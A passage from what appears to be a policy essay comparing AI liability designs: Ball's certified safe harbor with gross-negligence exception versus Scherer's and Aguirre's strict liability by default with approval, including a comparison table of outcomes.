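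Ball's answer is the rule that developers who share a certifier all lose protection together. If one developer's model caused a disaster after lax oversight, competitors with the same certifier would lose their immunity too, so developers would have a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. This might work in an industry with many companies, but there are few frontier developers, and Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations probably had the expertise to certify them. If most developers used the same certifier, a commission might hesitate to remove their protection all at once.

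The most serious objection is that immunity gives a certified developer no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose the developer discovers that a $1 million filter would prevent $10 million of expected harm from misuse, but the standard does not mention such filters. With full immunity, adding the filter would not reduce the developer's liability, even though leaving it out would be a breach under ordinary negligence. The Judiciary Committee added that companies using certified models would have a reason not to look for dangers, because finding them could expose the companies to accusations of causing harm intentionally.

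Ball's exception for gross negligence might apply if the danger was serious and the fix was cheap, and the certifier could add the filter to its next standard. Negligence law does not reward developers for exceeding reasonable care either. But reasonable care can require a new precaution as soon as it becomes worthwhile, without waiting for someone to revise a written standard.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of trial lawyers, argued that a developer can already cite its compliance with a good standard in court, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier set a bad one. This argument is convincing against full immunity but weaker against a presumption, since a claimant can still win by showing that the standard was inadequate.

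### Starting from strict liability

The reverse design makes developers strictly liable unless they obtain approval. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed a version in which a government agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would be strictly liable for the harm those systems caused. Makers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence.

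Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Its developers would be strictly liable by default. They would face ordinary fault-based liability instead if an approved body accepted their safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

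The table compares the two designs in a case where someone misuses a model and injures a bystander, assuming negligence is the only ordinary claim available.

| Developer | Ball's safe harbor | Strict liability by default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and careful | Not liable | Not liable |
| Approved, but careless in a way the standard missed | Not liable | Liable |
| Approved, but grossly negligent | Liable | Liable |
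| Not approved, but careful | Not liable | Liable |
| Not approved and careless | Liable | Liable |

Both designs protect a developer that complied, took reasonable care and still caused harm. They differ when a developer complied but was careless in a way the standard did not cover. Ball would leave the loss with the victim, while Scherer and Aguirre would let the victim sue for negligence.

The reverse design also gives careful developers a stronger reason to seek approval. If courts apply negligence accurately, the careful developer in the earlier example owes nothing for its remaining $4 million of expected harm. Ball's safe harbor therefore spares it only legal costs and the risk of a mistaken verdict. Under strict liability by default, approval would spare it the whole $4 million.

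The drawback is that approved developers would still face the juries that Ball wants to avoid. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty about verdicts by requiring courts to presume that an approved developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise.

Lenient approval would do less damage under this design, because approval would never excuse ordinary carelessness. Strict approval could leave all developers strictly liable, since an honest approval body would reject every safety case if nobody can yet show that a frontier model is safe. That might deter the richest companies from releasing such models, but a company with few assets might release one without approval because it could not pay for a catastrophe anyway.
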